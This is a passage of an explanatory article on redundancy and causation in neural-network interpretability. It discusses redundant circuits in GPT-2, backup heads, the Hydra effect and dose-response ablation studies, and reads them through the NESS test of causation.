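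A smaller finding from the same paper is more like the eleven heads. Chen and colleagues found three edges that reach 86.7% accuracy by themselves. The edges run from the input to the first layer of neurons, from there to a late attention head, and from that head to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%.

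Any two of the three edges are enough to produce the answer, as in a majority vote. On almost every prompt, no edge is a but-for cause. But on at least 68% of prompts, removing the second and third edges together changed the answer, although removing either alone did not. If the other components kept their actual activations, both edges are NESS elements on those prompts.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The three edges form a chain, so cutting it in one place should do as much damage as cutting it in two. Also, a model that had only lost the relevant information would be right about half the time, so an accuracy of 31% means the damaged model chose the wrong name more often than the right one. Setting edges to zero seems to have given later components misleading input, which Li and Janson call spoofing, as well as depriving them of information.

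How much the circuits vary depends partly on how researchers define the outcome, because there are fewer ways to produce a more precisely defined outcome. With another search method, circuits that only had to select the right name overlapped by as little as 6.4%. When they also had to reproduce the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 34%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the variety of circuits to the number of possible subsets of edges. With so many subsets, some have almost the same total effect, and the remaining difference falls within a large enough margin. Because there are so many subset sums, nearly every supporting component of a large network is also a NESS element.

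### Networks small enough to search completely

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed that networks small enough to examine completely can have more than one explanation. One of their networks has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran its possible circuits separately and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

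They then asked which logical operation each neuron in a working circuit might perform, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

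These counts overstate the amount of redundancy, because a working circuit may contain a smaller one that also works. The counted circuits also ran in isolation, like the circuits in GPT-2, so their success doesn't show that the intact network's output was overdetermined.

Having many circuits for one behavior is a problem for a researcher who presents one of them as the mechanism, but not for the NESS test. Chen and colleagues advise against presenting a single circuit this way. Méloux and colleagues allow that several explanations may be acceptable if their purpose is to predict or control a network.

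### Features spread over many units

Some features seem overdetermined because many units carry them at once. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model with units that perform logical operations. One unit distinguishes function words such as "the" from content words such as "river". Ablating it changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a measure of prediction error).

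According to the paper, training distributes each feature across many units, so no single unit is necessary. It recommends that researchers remove the feature from all of the units together. Because the units are active at the same time, this arrangement would be overdetermination. Ablating a unit that did nothing would have an equally small effect, so ablating one unit proves little. But the paper also reports that joint ablation did more damage than the sum of the separate effects, which would not happen if the units were all idle.

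Redundancy of this kind may increase during training. In the preprint *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), removing single heads identified the parts of a circuit soon after it formed. By the end of training, no single head met the preprint's criterion in models with 410 million and one billion parameters. The preprint attributes this change to circuits spreading into redundant copies, but a weaker signal from single heads is indirect evidence of such copies.

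### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Mueller classified the best-known examples of redundancy in language models as preemption. In 2022, Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads in GPT-2 small. Chen and colleagues describe these heads as largely inactive until a researcher ablates the main ones. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that later layers of a language model can compensate when a researcher ablates an earlier one, and named this the Hydra effect.

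Gong and colleagues measured how hard GPT-2's eight known backup heads are to detect. They ranked the 141 heads other than the three main ones and scored each ranking by how often a backup head came above a non-backup head. Chance would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1. Ranking the heads by the effect of ablating each one in the intact model scored 0.60. Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the three main heads were removed scored 0.94.

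### Is a backup really silent?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) doubt that ablation switches on backup components. They argue that the components that seem to compensate were already responding to the main component in the intact model, often by counteracting it. Ablation removes what they were counteracting, and the output recovers somewhat.

An ordinary ablation can't distinguish between these accounts, because it compares only two states of the main component. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of its signal instead. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each model accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The strength of those neurons' signal, λ, is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the signal favors neither verdict, and −1 when the neurons behave as if the statement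 had the opposite truth value.

A backup that waits for the main signal to fail would stay at its normal level until λ fell far enough, and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues found that a straight line described most of the components they tested:

contribution = b + gλ

Here b is what the component contributes when the main signal is absent, and g is how strongly it responds to that signal. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope g that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The lines also predicted the results at intermediate strengths left out of the fit, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights were linked to words for truth and falsity, so negative slopes may be less common among other components.

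In a normal run, λ is 1 and the component contributes b + g. The following classification applies the NESS test to components with a negative slope and a positive b, with zero as the reference value:

- **If b + g is negative**, the component opposed the verdict in the original run and would support it once the main signal was gone. It is not a cause of the verdict, but it was never silent either, so this is not ordinary preemption.
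- **If b + g is zero**, the component contributes nothing until the main signal weakens. The NESS test treats it as a silent backup, and this is preemption.
- **If b + g is positive**, the component already supported the verdict and would support it more strongly after an ablation. It can be a NESS element, and if the support exceeded what the verdict needed, this is overdetermination.

One neuron in Google's Gemma-2-9B is an example of the first kind. Its contribution to the verdict rose from −2.1 in the normal run to +3.9 when Ahmad and colleagues pushed the main signal far enough in the opposite direction.

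GPT-2's backup heads may belong partly to the third kind. Seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in GPT-2's name-choosing circuit followed a straight line, all with negative slopes. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the backup heads' values in the intact model with values from another prompt, the margin fell (a positive score of 0.74). Heads that contributed nothing on either prompt would have scored about zero. The replacement values could account for some of the drop, and the two studies may not have tested the same heads. Still, calling GPT-2's backups a pure case of preemption seems too simple.

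Compensation can also come from several sources at once. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. These heads retrieve information from earlier in the text. As more of them were removed, backup heads responded more strongly. Other heads normally suppress tokens that the model is inclined to copy, and this suppression fell almost to zero by the tenth removal. That fits the idea that ablation can weaken an opposing effect.

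The experiment also removed the retrieval heads' contribution from the inputs of selected backup heads while leaving it in place elsewhere. The backups hardly responded, so an earlier change elsewhere in the network, rather than the loss of that direct input, must have made them more active after a full ablation.

Each removal therefore changes what the remaining heads contribute. A researcher can't use the heads' contributions in the intact model to calculate how many must be removed to change an output, although this works for the eleven heads. A head's contribution after other heads have been removed also doesn't show whether it was a cause on the original prompt.
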